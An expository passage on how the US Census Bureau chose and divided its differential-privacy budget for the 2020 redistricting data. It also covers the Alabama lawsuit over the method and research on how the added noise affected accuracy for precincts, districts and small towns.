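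Better post-processing can recover accuracy without weakening privacy. *Denoising the US Census* (2026) presents a replacement post-processing method called BlueDown, which reduced errors in a range of county and tract statistics by 9 to 44 percent with the same privacy guarantee and the same constraints. Some of the inaccuracy that users blamed on epsilon was therefore avoidable without raising epsilon.

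### How the Bureau split the budget

In June 2021, after a decision by its internal policy committee, the Bureau announced a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting file. The total was 17.14 for the person tables plus 2.47 for the housing tables, according to the Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*.

These epsilons come with a second number, delta (δ), because bell-shaped noise cannot meet the strict definition of differential privacy. It meets a looser one, which adds delta to the right-hand side of the original inequality. The Bureau set delta at 10^−10, or one in ten billion. Abowd and colleagues describe delta as an upper limit on the probability that the stated epsilon fails to hold. Because the total population is fixed, neighbouring datasets now have the same number of records and differ only in the contents of one record.

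The Bureau did its accounting in another unit, rho (ρ), which is easier to use with bell-shaped noise. Rhos add up across tables, as epsilons do. The variance of the noise in a table's counts is 1 divided by the table's rho, so a rho of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 10. The redistricting file had a total rho of 2.63, with 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing. The Bureau published how it divided both amounts, so anyone can work out the size of the noise.

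| Level | Share of person budget | Part of that share spent on total population | Standard deviation of noise in total population | Share of housing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none (exact) | none | 0.5% |
| State | 35.1% | 92% | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| County | 10.9% | 76% | 2.2 | 8.5% |
| Tract | 16.8% | 38% | 2.5 | 35.5% |
| Block group | 30.6% | 42% | 1.8 | 42.9% |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.1% | 89 | 12.1% |

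The state row applies to the tribal part and the remainder of a state, because the total for the whole state is exact. The noisy total for a block is almost useless. The algorithm estimates a block's population mainly from the accurate total for its block group and from the block's 2,016 detailed cells, each of which has noise of about 3. In the 2010 test, the final block totals were off by 4.9 people on average, and the county totals by less than 2.

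The division of the privacy budget among geographic levels matters as much as its total. In April 2021 the Census Bureau released a trial version with an epsilon of 10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing. The trial allocated half of the person budget to blocks, compared with 4 percent in the final version, so the block level's rho fell from 0.53 to 0.10 even though total rho more than doubled. The final version therefore protected information about which block a person lived on better than the trial had, despite its much larger epsilon.

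### What 19.61 guarantees

Taken at face value, an epsilon of 19.61 is a weak guarantee. It lets one person's record change an attacker's odds by a factor of up to e^19.61, or about 330 million. An attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion could end up more than 99 percent sure.

Part of the size comes from how the Bureau added up. It converted the two rhos to epsilons separately and then summed them, to make comparison with its earlier releases easier. Abowd and colleagues say that it is more accurate to add the rhos first and convert the sum. The standard conversion is

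ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)),

and for a rho of 2.63 it gives an epsilon of 18.2. This lowers the factor from 330 million to about 80 million without changing a single published figure. The April version appears with both totals, 12.2 in the Bureau's announcement and 11.14 in the paper. The choice of delta matters too. With the same noise, a delta of one in 100,000 gives an epsilon of 13.6, and a delta of 10^−15 gives 21.7.

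Epsilon is so large here because it describes an unlucky draw of the noise that occurs at most once in ten billion draws. In a typical draw, the odds change by a factor closer to e^ρ, about 13 for the person tables.

The total also assumes that every count at every level helps the attacker, but most questions about a person involve only some of the counts. If an attacker knows everything about Alice except which block of her block group she lives on, only the block-level counts can help, because moving her within the block group leaves all the others unchanged. If the attacker lacks only her race and Hispanic origin, only tables that include either one can help. The published shares of the total give a rho for each case. Treating the noise as an ordinary bell curve, one can then calculate how often an ideal attacker, who knows every other record, could choose correctly between two equally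 likely possibilities.

| What the attacker wants to learn | Rho | Epsilon at δ = 10^−10 | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Best success rate between two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the record, including location | 2.56 | 17.9 | about 60 million | 87% |
| Race and Hispanic origin | 1.02 | 10.7 | about 44,000 | 76% |
| Block within a block group | 0.10 | 3.2 | 24 | 59% |

A coin flip would be right half the time, so the noise gives partial protection. These figures leave out whatever the attacker learns from the invariants. They also show that an epsilon means little without the method behind it. In the earlier example of a single count with Laplace noise, the snooper learned the answer almost every time at an epsilon of 10, while here the ideal attacker is wrong about a quarter of the time at an epsilon of 10.7.

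Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, defends large epsilons with a similar example. Suppose a person picks one of 3,790 emoji, and a program reports the true choice 75 percent of the time and a random other emoji otherwise. Its epsilon is about 9.3, because the true emoji is thousands of times more likely to be reported than any particular wrong one, even though a quarter of the reports are false. The example is reassuring only if the attacker starts with little idea of the answer. An attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two emoji, and then sees one of them reported, can be almost certain that it is the true one.

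Defenders can also point out that the 2020 system has a bound, which swapping lacked. In the Bureau's own test of the system, the reconstruction attack fell far short of what that bound allows, doing little better than random guessing on the most exposed residents.

Critics who call the bound empty still have a point, because a factor of 60 million rules out almost nothing. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the system's effect on redistricting, describes its overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood". At this epsilon, the public reassurance relied largely on experiments with particular attackers, the kind of evidence differential privacy was meant to replace, and the failure of one attack does not show that a better one would fail. Cyffers replies that privacy risk is hard to measure under any method, and that other methods hide the difficulty. That is a good argument against returning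 to secret swapping, but it doesn't make an epsilon of 19.61 a strong guarantee.

### More private than the Bureau said

Su, Su and Wang (2024), in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think*, found that the Bureau's published guarantee understated, at every geographic level, the protection people had received. The Bureau itself had asked whether this was the case.

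Their method, called f-differential privacy, treats an attack as a statistical test. The attacker tries to tell whether the census contains Alice's real record or a different one, and can err with either a false alarm or a miss. If the data revealed nothing, an attacker who accepted false alarms 5 percent of the time would miss 95 percent of the time. The more the data reveal, the lower the miss rate. Su and colleagues calculate the lowest possible miss rate for every false-alarm rate, and track this curve as the counts accumulate. The Bureau instead summarized the privacy loss from each count by its rho, added these up, and converted the total to epsilon. This gives a valid upper limit, but summarizing and converting the losses sacrifices some precision.

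*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives an example from this work. For the national counts alone, the Bureau's method gives an epsilon of 2.63 at a delta of 10^−11, while the more exact method gives 2.32 for the same noise. The largest change in odds therefore falls from a factor of about 14 to about 10.

Su and colleagues conclude that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of the noise by 15 to 25 percent while keeping nearly the same guarantee. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical error in a noisy count would have fallen by 8 to 13 percent. The gain in the published tables could differ because they also depend on post-processing.

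The 2024 calculation relied on two simplifications, that neighbouring datasets differ by an added or removed record and that the combined counts all have the same amount of noise. It also needed about 1,000 hours of computer time for one way of dividing the budget. Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, removed both simplifications and cut the time to half an hour. They applied their method to the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, a later, more detailed release that, according to the Census Bureau, includes the six redistricting tables unchanged. That file has a rho of 4.96, which the standard formula converts to an epsilon of 26.34. Su and colleagues checked all 946 combinations of the budget divisions used in different places and again found possible savings of 15 to 25 percent.

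An agency can therefore lower its published epsilon without adding noise, by calculating it more precisely. The lower epsilon is still a provable bound, unlike an AI risk estimate that rests on a more optimistic assumption. But a numeric limit is incomplete without its accounting rules. A law capping epsilon at 19 would have banned the redistricting file if the Bureau converted the two rhos separately and allowed it if the Bureau added them first. Such a law would have to specify delta, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the conversion method and which published figures count toward the total.

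Su and colleagues call the extra noise unnecessary, which is true if the Bureau wanted the most accurate data that a fixed privacy guarantee allowed. But according to Abowd and colleagues, the Bureau mostly set accuracy goals first and then looked for the smallest budget that would meet them. With better privacy accounting, it might have added the same noise and announced a smaller epsilon.

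## 2018 to 2021: who chose epsilon and who contested the choice

Mathematics can show how much accuracy the Census Bureau loses at each epsilon, but not how much loss it should accept. In 2018 John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, and the economist Ian Schmutte proposed a rule for choosing epsilon, but it required evidence that nobody had. The Bureau left the choice to a committee of its executives, who relied on accuracy tests and comments from data users. Alabama then asked a federal court to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy at any epsilon.

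### A rule for choosing epsilon

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) treat privacy and accurate statistics as public goods. Every resident gets the same epsilon and every user reads the same tables, whatever they would have preferred. The agency must therefore choose one combination of privacy and accuracy for the whole country, and Abowd and Schmutte argue that it should choose the one with the greatest total benefit.

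In their model, each unit of epsilon costs a person an amount k, and each unit of accuracy is worth an amount b to that person. Both amounts vary from person to person. Accuracy, written I, is the expected squared error of the published figures with a minus sign in front, so less error means more accuracy. The agency has found the best combination when

dI/dε = k̄ / b̄,

where the bars mark averages over the population. The left side is the rate at which accuracy improves as epsilon rises. The right side is the improvement people would want in return for the lost privacy. If the left side is larger, the public would gain from a higher epsilon, and if it is smaller, from a lower one.

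Abowd and Schmutte's worked example is Title I, a federal programme that funds school districts according to how many disadvantaged children they have. If the Bureau published that number for each of about 13,000 districts with Laplace noise, the expected squared errors would add up to 26,000/ε², so accuracy would improve at a rate of 52,000/ε³ as epsilon rose. For the right side, they multiply 46 million school-age children by a loss of $1,400 each per unit of epsilon. They divide the result by 20 million, the average square of the spending per pupil in the funding formula, and get 3,220. The two sides are equal at an epsilon of about 2.5.

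This calculation gives privacy and accuracy equal weight. One could argue for less weight on privacy, because badly allocated money affects everyone while only the children's records are at risk. Abowd and Schmutte therefore also try a weight of 0.15, the number of school-age children divided by the rest of the population. They compare both results with an epsilon of 0.1, closer to what privacy advocates recommend.

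| Basis for the choice | Epsilon | Typical error in a district's funding | Error per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on privacy and accuracy | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| Privacy weighted at 0.15 of accuracy | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| Fixed in advance | 0.1 | about $63,000 | about $18 |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the error per pupil would pay for seven days of school lunches.

The weak point of this example is the assumed loss of $1,400, roughly the average loss of an identity theft victim. It is hard to see how anyone could steal a child's identity from a count of eligible pupils. Abowd and Schmutte present the figure only as a reference point for a stylized example. The best epsilon is inversely proportional to the cube root of the assumed loss, so a loss of $14 would raise it from 2.5 to about 11.7.

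The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to epsilon, but the worst-case harm grows with e^ε − 1, which is close to epsilon only when epsilon is small. When epsilon is 2.52, e^ε − 1 is 11.4, so the example gives little guidance about an epsilon as large as the 19.61 the Bureau eventually chose.

Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that it is unclear how the attitudes to privacy recorded in opinion surveys relate to what people would do if their risk changed. They also found "virtually no evidence on the social value of public statistics." In 2018, no agency had the information it would need to apply their rule.

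Swapping, the Bureau's earlier method of protecting privacy, had left the number of residents and adults in every block exact, in effect giving all the weight to accuracy. An attacker who knew where everyone else lived could therefore always work out which block the remaining person lived on. For 2020 the Bureau decided to add noise to these counts, and this became Alabama's main complaint in its lawsuit.

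### The committee and the first demonstration file

The Census Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose epsilon. According to *New DAS Phase*, a Bureau newsletter from early 2021, only senior career executives sat on the committee, so political appointees and outside experts had no vote.

The Census Bureau (2019) had released a small prototype in March 2019, using data from a test census in Providence County, Rhode Island. In August the committee approved a more useful release, for which staff would run the new system on the 2010 census and publish the results so that people could compare them with tables they already knew.

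On 12 September 2019 the committee met to choose an epsilon for this file. *2020 Census Data Products* (National Academies, 2020), the proceedings of a workshop held that December, reports that Bureau staff had shown the committee the results of running the system on Virginia's records at nine epsilons from 0.01 to 16. At 0.01, some counties lost half of their population while others tripled. Matthew Spence, a Bureau demographer, said that the age chart for the small city of Winchester at that setting showed that "basically everyone is 46 and female." At 1, county totals were within 10 percent of the truth.

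The committee also saw how the reconstruction attack performed against the new system. The version of the attack the Bureau was then citing had correctly re-identified 17 percent of the population from the 2010 tables. At an epsilon of 16, this fell to 8.2 percent. David Van Riper, the Minnesota critic of the attack, read the Bureau's chart as showing about 6 percent at an epsilon of 6. He recalled a rate of only 0.1 percent for another Bureau survey and asked how the two compared. Philip Leclerc of the Bureau replied that any such rate has to be compared with a baseline, because some correct matches come from legitimate inference, and that the staff had not yet settled the question. The committee could see that a lower epsilon reduced the rate, but it had no agreed target.

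It chose a total epsilon of 6, with 4 for the person tables and 2 for the housing tables. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) gave the Bureau's long-term goal as the lowest epsilon that would support the "legitimate needs" of data users. This goal puts no ceiling on epsilon, although it sounds protective of privacy. If users need an epsilon of 20, the goal allows 20. Abowd and Schmutte's rule is stricter because it counts a need only if meeting it is worth the resulting loss of privacy.

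### From 6 to 19.61

The Bureau released four more demonstration files before it made its final choice.

| Date | Epsilon for people | Epsilon for housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| May, September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| June 2021 (final decision) | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau's 2019 memorandum gives 2.0 for housing in the first file, but in April 2021 the Bureau wrote that all four earlier files had used 0.5.

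The October 2019 file alarmed many users. At the December workshop, Qian Cai of the University of Virginia said the file would change the teenage pregnancy rate in the small city of Emporia from 5 to 66 percent. Others objected that populous counties lost people while small ones gained them. The research institute Data & Society (2019) wrote that month that many people with a stake in the census "simply do not know what to think."

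When participants asked which epsilons the Bureau was considering for 2020, Spence could not tell them. Leclerc advised them not to fixate on particular values. He asked instead which uses of the data the file served badly and how much accuracy each required. This was sensible advice while the algorithm was still changing, but it meant the Bureau was collecting opinions about accuracy and not about the trade-off between accuracy and privacy.

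One participant asked why the Bureau did not keep every block's total population exact. Spence answered that each exact figure uses up the budget and makes other results much noisier. Leclerc suggested that a better remedy was a larger epsilon, with a bigger share for total population. The staff were therefore recommending an increase more than a year before it happened.

The Bureau held epsilon roughly constant through November 2020, so that any improvement from one file to the next would come from the algorithm. Users still reported unacceptable errors. The Bureau replied in its newsletter that the fixed epsilon was now the cause and that it would use a larger epsilon for the next file.

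After more than 600 trial runs, the committee more than doubled the total epsilon. The Bureau first disclosed the new values on 13 April 2021, in a court declaration for the Alabama case. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports an average error of 5 people in a county's population. Mistakes in the 2010 census itself, such as missed or double-counted residents, had left county totals uncertain by an average of 960 people. The Bureau planned to release the April data in two versions, one with the new budget and one with the old, so that users could see the effect of the extra epsilon.

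The committee made its final decision on 8 June. The Census Bureau (2021) announced it the next day and listed the comments it had acted on. Users had found that the April file was less accurate than before for tribal areas and other places that do not fit the system's hierarchy, so the Bureau redrew its internal geography. It changed the post-processing to reduce bias between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones. It allocated more epsilon to race and ethnicity, to towns and tracts, and to the share of homes that were occupied. It refused one request, for nearly perfect block data, because meeting it would have made a working privacy system impossible.

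The Bureau had more than tripled epsilon since the first file, and critics could fairly ask whether it had loosened the guarantee until the complaints stopped. But the Bureau had called the 2019 value provisional from the start, and the epsilons are not strictly comparable because the first file used a different kind of noise and covered more tables. Between April and June the committee also gave better protection to one fact, which block a person lives on. The average error in a block's population rose from about 3 people to about 5, although the Bureau may not have calculated the two averages in the same way.

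Yet all five groups of comments in the June announcement asked for more accuracy or less bias, and none asked for more privacy. This was partly because of how the Bureau consulted people. Anyone with the 2010 tables could use a demonstration file to find the errors in their own town's data, but residents couldn't use one to learn how exposed they were. The Bureau also published accuracy targets but no limit on epsilon. The increase in epsilon from April to June alone multiplied the largest change in odds that the guarantee allows by more than 1,600.

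The process responded mainly to people who wanted better data. Abowd and Schmutte's rule calls for the average preference of the whole population, including residents who never use census tables and might care more about their privacy. The Bureau considered those residents' interests only through its own understanding of its legal duty. That duty ruled out nearly exact block counts but did not set a maximum epsilon for the committee.

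### Alabama v. Department of Commerce

On 10 March 2021 the State of Alabama, Congressman Robert Aderholt and two Alabama voters sued the Commerce Department and the Census Bureau. A panel of three federal judges heard the case. The complaint (State of Alabama, 2021) relied on Section 141 of the Census Act, which entitles states to "tabulations of population" for redistricting, and on Section 209 of a 1997 law, which lets an aggrieved person challenge an unlawful statistical method. The plaintiffs argued that a tabulation with deliberate errors was not what Congress had promised. They also claimed that noise would unconstitutionally dilute votes and that the Bureau had adopted the method unlawfully and arbitrarily. Four more claims concerned the late delivery of the data, which the Bureau had blamed on the pandemic.

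The State of Alabama's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Combined Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2021) opens with a September 2020 email to Abowd from James Whitehorne, who ran the Bureau's redistricting data office. Whitehorne accepted the duty to protect the data but feared that the Bureau was "harming the very same people we are protecting." He reminded Abowd that voting rights lawyers at the Justice Department had told them both how much accuracy mattered in small areas.

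The reply also quotes a Bureau document from the same month that calls exact block totals "legally mandated" and cites a 2000 agreement with the Justice Department to keep such counts exact. Abowd had already concluded that exact block totals would "break" the new system. In another email, he dismissed as "garbage" the idea that the law required the Bureau to keep certain populations exact. The opposing side took these phrases from a longer exchange, and they do not prove that Abowd was wrong about the law, but they do show that Bureau staff disagreed about whether the choice was theirs to make.

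The government's case relied mainly on Abowd's sworn declarations. According to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data* (2021), his declaration of 13 April described the Bureau's duty of confidentiality and the results of the reconstruction attack. He also told the court that a properly tuned algorithm would let those who draw districts "remain confident in the accuracy" of district totals. The plaintiffs quote this assurance in a later filing, *Plaintiffs Reply in Support of their Motion*. He argued that errors in single blocks largely cancel out across a district.

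The plaintiffs submitted expert reports from the demographer Steven Ruggles, who had compared the reconstruction attack with chance, and the political scientist Michael Barber, who showed that the demonstration files distorted small places most. They later tried to add a second report by another expert, Thomas Bryan. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement* (2021), the government also criticized a new study by Kenny and colleagues of how the noise would affect redistricting. It cited two Princeton researchers, who urged "skepticism" until the study had passed peer review, and a group of computer scientists, who thought it rested on a "common but serious mistake."

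In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021), issued on 29 June, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused to block the method. Its reasons had little to do with privacy or statistics, so the judges did not have to decide which experts were right.

Alabama itself could not sue under Section 209, because Congress had defined an aggrieved person to include residents, members of Congress and either chamber of Congress, but had not mentioned states. Alabama had called the suggestion that it conduct its own count "silly," but its constitution allows one when a federal census is unsatisfactory, so the court also doubted that the state could blame the Bureau for its difficulties.

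Aderholt and the two voters counted as aggrieved persons, but they had sued too early. The Bureau had not yet released the final data, so nobody knew whether their districts would lose or gain from the noise. The plaintiffs had relied on Barber's evidence, but the judges reasoned from it that if small places tend to gain people, the method might protect some voters' influence instead of diluting it. They also noted that the final epsilon was much higher than in the demonstration files, so the data would be more accurate.

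The court found that the plaintiffs had waited too long to seek an emergency order on their claim that the Bureau had adopted the method arbitrarily. They sued about 42 months after the Bureau first announced differential privacy in September 2017, and 27 months after it published its formal plan in December 2018. They said they had not understood the extent of the harm until November 2020, when the Bureau announced which figures it would keep exact. The court rejected this explanation because they had also argued that epsilon was "immaterial" and that the method was unlawful at any value, which meant they could have sued in 2017.

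These two findings concern different claims and do not contradict each other, but together they made the decision hard to challenge in time. Voters could not show that the noise had harmed them until the data were released, and by then a remedy would have disrupted redistricting already under way. The judges expressly left the voters free to return once the final data were out, and allowed the claim of arbitrary adoption and most of the claims about delay to continue. The plaintiffs pursued neither option. The court granted their request to drop the case on 9 September 2021, according to the American Redistricting Project, a month after the redistricting file appeared.

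The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether "tabulations of population" must be exact or whether the Bureau had followed the right procedure in adopting differential privacy. The court also did not decide whether an epsilon of 19.61 protects people well enough to satisfy Section 9. Alabama had no reason to raise that question because it wanted less noise, and nobody in the case argued for more.

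### Who had the right to decide

The Bureau's claim to choose epsilon rested on its legal duties and expertise. The court explained that the Constitution gives Congress control of the census, and Congress delegates it to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the Bureau assists. Leaving epsilon to career officials also kept the choice away from politicians with an interest in where the errors fell. But voters could not remove those officials, and Congress had never told them how much accuracy they could give up for privacy.

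Alabama argued that this discretion was dangerous. Under a fixed budget, more accuracy for one group meant less for another, and the Bureau had said that it would give some racial and ethnic groups priority. In Alabama's view, Congress had required accurate counts to prevent such manipulation. The Bureau's priorities had a lawful purpose, since the Justice Department and the courts need reliable figures on race to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Even so, differential privacy provided no basis for preferring the committee's division of the budget to any other.

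Legislative leaders from Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi, Nevada, Oklahoma and Vermont joined the State Government Leadership Foundation (2021) in asking to file a brief supporting Alabama. State legislators have a democratic mandate to draw districts and need the data to do it, but their stake in the result weakens their claim to decide for everyone else. Data users had a similarly mixed claim, because they knew better than the committee how an error would affect a town's figures but bore little of the privacy risk.

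Outside experts advised the Census Bureau, but the Bureau chose epsilon itself. Its *Memorandum 2020.07* (2020) introduces a report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The Bureau had asked JASON to check whether it had properly assessed its vulnerability to attack, and to suggest ways of presenting the trade-off that made users' choices explicit. The National Academies gave critics a public forum at the 2019 workshop and later reviewed the whole census. In an appendix to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the reviewers object that the privacy budget limits the overall difference between two sets of possible outputs, without regard to which differences matter. They also had to withdraw a statement in an early version of the report about what the budget implied for the odds of disclosure. A panel of experts might have given the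 choice of epsilon more legitimacy, but its members would have had difficulty with the number too.

Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, worked with Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan to interview people who had implemented the method. They found no agreement on how to choose epsilon, so in *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!* (2019) they called for a public Epsilon Registry, where organizations would disclose their choices so that others could compare and question them.

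The Census Bureau did much of what they wanted for its own data. It published each epsilon and how it divided the budget, and promised to release the program code. Such disclosure was still not routine elsewhere in 2024, when Nanayakkara and Hullman were advising policymakers to look for ways to make these decisions public and auditable. A registry would also have to record how each organization divided its budget, because a reader who saw only the Bureau's totals for April and June might conclude that every kind of protection had weakened.

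## 2019 to 2024: who bore the loss of accuracy

The Census Bureau's committee chose one epsilon for the whole country, but the resulting errors mattered far more in some places than in others. Even a small total error can fall mainly on a few communities. Researchers have measured the total error fairly well and its distribution in part, but they have much less evidence on whether the communities that lost accuracy also gained privacy.

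### Mixed precincts lost people

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), the study that the government had criticized in the Alabama case, appeared in revised form in October 2021. The researchers compared both versions of the April 2021 demonstration data, which had total epsilons of 12.2 and 4.5, with the published 2010 tables. They made the comparison for each precinct, an area whose voters share a polling place, because mapmakers build electoral districts out of precincts.

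At an epsilon of 12.2, the average precinct's population differed from the published figure by 18 people, or about 1 percent. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the precincts of eight states to see whether these errors followed a pattern. A precinct's racial mix, voting record, turnout and population density explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation, so most of it looked random. But the system also systematically moved people from racially mixed precincts to homogeneous ones. Moderately Democratic precincts lost people too, and precincts with high turnout gained them. These effects averaged 5 to 15 people per precinct. The census doesn't ask about party, so the partisan pattern must reflect the link between party and race.

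Random errors largely cancel when a mapmaker joins hundreds of precincts, but errors in the same direction add up. The 2021 preprint *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* reports an average change of 308 people across 70 congressional districts. In two districts in and around Philadelphia, the average was 2,151, about 0.3 percent of a district's population.

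US courts require congressional districts to have nearly equal populations, a principle known as "one person, one vote". To test whether maps drawn from the 12.2 file would meet this rule, the researchers had a computer use it to draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts. Each district could differ from the average population by at most 0.1 percent, or about 700 people. When the researchers measured the same maps with the published 2010 counts, 9,915 broke the limit. Maps with smaller districts did worse, and in some cases every map of the Louisiana State Senate failed even with a limit of 1 percent.

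The researchers also re-examined a school district in East Ramapo, New York, where a court had found that the election system violated the Voting Rights Act. They estimated each voter's race from name, address, and the census figures for the voter's block, and drew 10,000 plans for nine seats. In 6,774 of these plans, the 2010 tables showed two seats with a majority of Black or Hispanic voters. In 58 percent of those plans, the 12.2 file showed only one such seat or none. It never showed more such seats than the 2010 tables did. Kenny and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one case, but it illustrates how errors in block data can affect who is represented on a local board.

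The Bureau then released a demonstration file with the final settings, and the researchers repeated their analysis in a postscript to the preprint. The largest change in any congressional district's population fell from 2,164 people to 319. The racial pattern persisted in precincts at about half its earlier strength. Kenny and colleagues thought no increase in epsilon was likely to remove it, because the Bureau had tuned the system for tracts and other units in its own hierarchy, which do not include precincts.

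### Why other researchers were reassured

In *Census TopDown*, Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin, JN Matthews and Bhushan Suwal found "reassuring evidence" that mapmakers could still balance districts and lawyers could still detect racially divided voting. The government quoted this finding to the Alabama court in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement*.

Cohen and his co-authors ran the Bureau's program themselves. They had no access to the confidential records, so they used records for Texas that other researchers had reconstructed from the published 2010 tables, much as the Bureau had done in its attack. They tried 20 ways of setting the privacy budget and ran the program 16 times for each.

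In their main test, they divided Dallas County, with about 2.4 million residents, into either 4 large districts or 175 small ones of 13,000 to 14,000 people. They built some districts from whole tracts and others from blocks. The algorithm measures each tract's population separately, so a district made of whole tracts avoids most of the error in single blocks. If a boundary cuts through a tract, the errors of the blocks on either side no longer cancel. Districts that a computer assembled from randomly scattered blocks usually had by far the largest errors. Compact districts made of blocks did much better, since only the tracts along their edges were split. With an epsilon of 1 for all levels below the nation, the small compact districts were off by a few hundred people at most, or roughly 1 to 2 percent.

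The researchers also examined a calculation that lawyers use in voting rights cases. An expert plots each precinct's racial makeup against its vote and fits a line. A steep line suggests that racial groups prefer different candidates. The noise flattened the line, which would make a valid case look weaker. The flattening came from very small precincts, which the simplest version of the method counts as heavily as large ones. When the researchers weighted precincts by votes cast, or left out the tiny ones, the distortion nearly disappeared. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) later studied nine localities in Texas and Arizona and again found the results reassuring.

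The demonstration files explain why Kenny and colleagues found smaller errors in districts after the final release, but not why they disagreed with Cohen's team. Cohen's team allowed the levels below the nation an epsilon of at most 2, while the 12.2 file gave blocks alone about 5. The teams differed more in what they tested and how much error they would accept. Kenny's team looked closely at single precincts and set strict limits for districts, while Cohen's team checked whether whole districts were approximately accurate.

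Their numbers are compatible for large districts. An average change of 308 people is about 0.04 percent of a congressional district. More than half of the states equalize these districts to within one person, a stricter standard than the 0.1 percent in the Pennsylvania test. Cohen and his co-authors argue that the census was never accurate enough to justify this practice and that the law does not require it. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance*, reply that courts and mapmakers still treat census figures as exact. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the Supreme Court called the census "less than perfect" but refused to accept its errors as an excuse for unequal districts. Kenny and colleagues knew of no redistricting case after the 2020 census in which anyone had accounted for the noise.

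Cohen's team has the better statistical argument, since 319 extra people in a district reduce the weight of each vote by less than 0.05 percent. But Kenny's team is right that a rule written for exact numbers does not become more flexible because the numbers are noisy. Mapmakers can still satisfy the rule with the published counts, and voters in a district that is too large cannot find out.

### Comparing the 2020 method with swapping

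Both teams needed something to compare the noisy figures with. In a 2022 essay, boyd and Sarathy argued that the dispute had exposed the "statistical illusions" of census data. Critics treated the published 2010 tables as the truth, although the Bureau had altered them too, by swapping household records.

Kenny and colleagues answered that swapping had left the total and adult population of every block unchanged, so their test of Pennsylvania's districts did compare the new system with the Bureau's original counts. Their answer works for population, but swapping could still change a block's racial counts. If the 2010 table shows 12 Black residents on a block and the demonstration file shows 9, the difference may come from the noise, the swapping or both.

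The Bureau made it possible to separate the two in April 2023, when it released the noisy counts from one of its test runs before post-processing, after first refusing to do so. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, used these counts to measure the errors without seeing the confidential data. Let T be the true number in the Bureau's confidential file, N the noisy count and Y the figure in a finished table. N is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it equals T on average. The average of Y − N over thousands of places is therefore an estimate of the bias in Y, even though T stays secret. For the typical size of the error they used

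average of (Y − N)² = average of (Y − T)² + variance of the noise.

The Bureau publishes the variance of the noise, so anyone can subtract that variance. The formula requires the errors in Y and N to be independent. This holds for the swapped tables. For the 2020 method, the researchers met the requirement by taking Y from a separate run of the algorithm.

For counts of racial groups, swapping and the 2020 method had errors of similar size, typically about 3 people per block. Neither had much bias on average. In the largest cities and towns, swapping tended to overcount White residents and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, and the 2020 method had less of this bias. For total population, swapping had no error, while the 2020 method was off by an average of 4.9 people per block.

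The 2025 study *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* used a swapping program that researchers wrote based on Bureau publications, court documents and interviews with staff. It too found that the two methods could have errors of similar size but biases in different directions. A change of method can therefore shift error in race counts from one group to another even if the total error stays about the same.

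These results partly support the Bureau's defenders, who say that people blamed visible noise for errors that older methods had hidden. Kenny and colleagues knew of no published error figures for the swapping used from 1990 to 2010, and they advise caution with small-area data from all of those censuses. Nanayakkara and Hullman warn that adding noise may reduce trust in an agency, especially if it kept its earlier methods secret. The defence holds for race counts but not for the population counts of blocks and small towns, where the privacy error was new.

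The 2023 study is limited because it estimates averages over many places, which can hide large errors in particular ones, and because the Bureau had released only two runs with the final settings. For towns and cities, the correlation between the population errors in the two runs was 0.57, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. For tracts it was about zero. Much of a town's error comes from post-processing and from how its boundaries fit the Bureau's hierarchy, so a town whose count is too low in one run is likely to have a low count in another.

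### The same error in a town and a city

Errors in most other statistics grow with the size of the place, but Kenny and colleagues found that errors from the privacy methods stayed roughly constant. Suppose a town of 100 people and a city of 100,000 each have an error of 5 people, about the average for a block. In each place, 8 percent of residents are over 80, and one in eight of them dies during the year. The death counts come from death certificates, which contain no census noise.

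| | Town of 100 | City of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 5 as a share of the population | 5% | 0.005% |
| True number of residents over 80 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Deaths among them | 1 | 1,000 |
| True death rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Rate if the count of over-80s is 5 too high | 7.7% | 12.49% |
| Rate if the count of over-80s is 5 too low | 33.3% | 12.51% |

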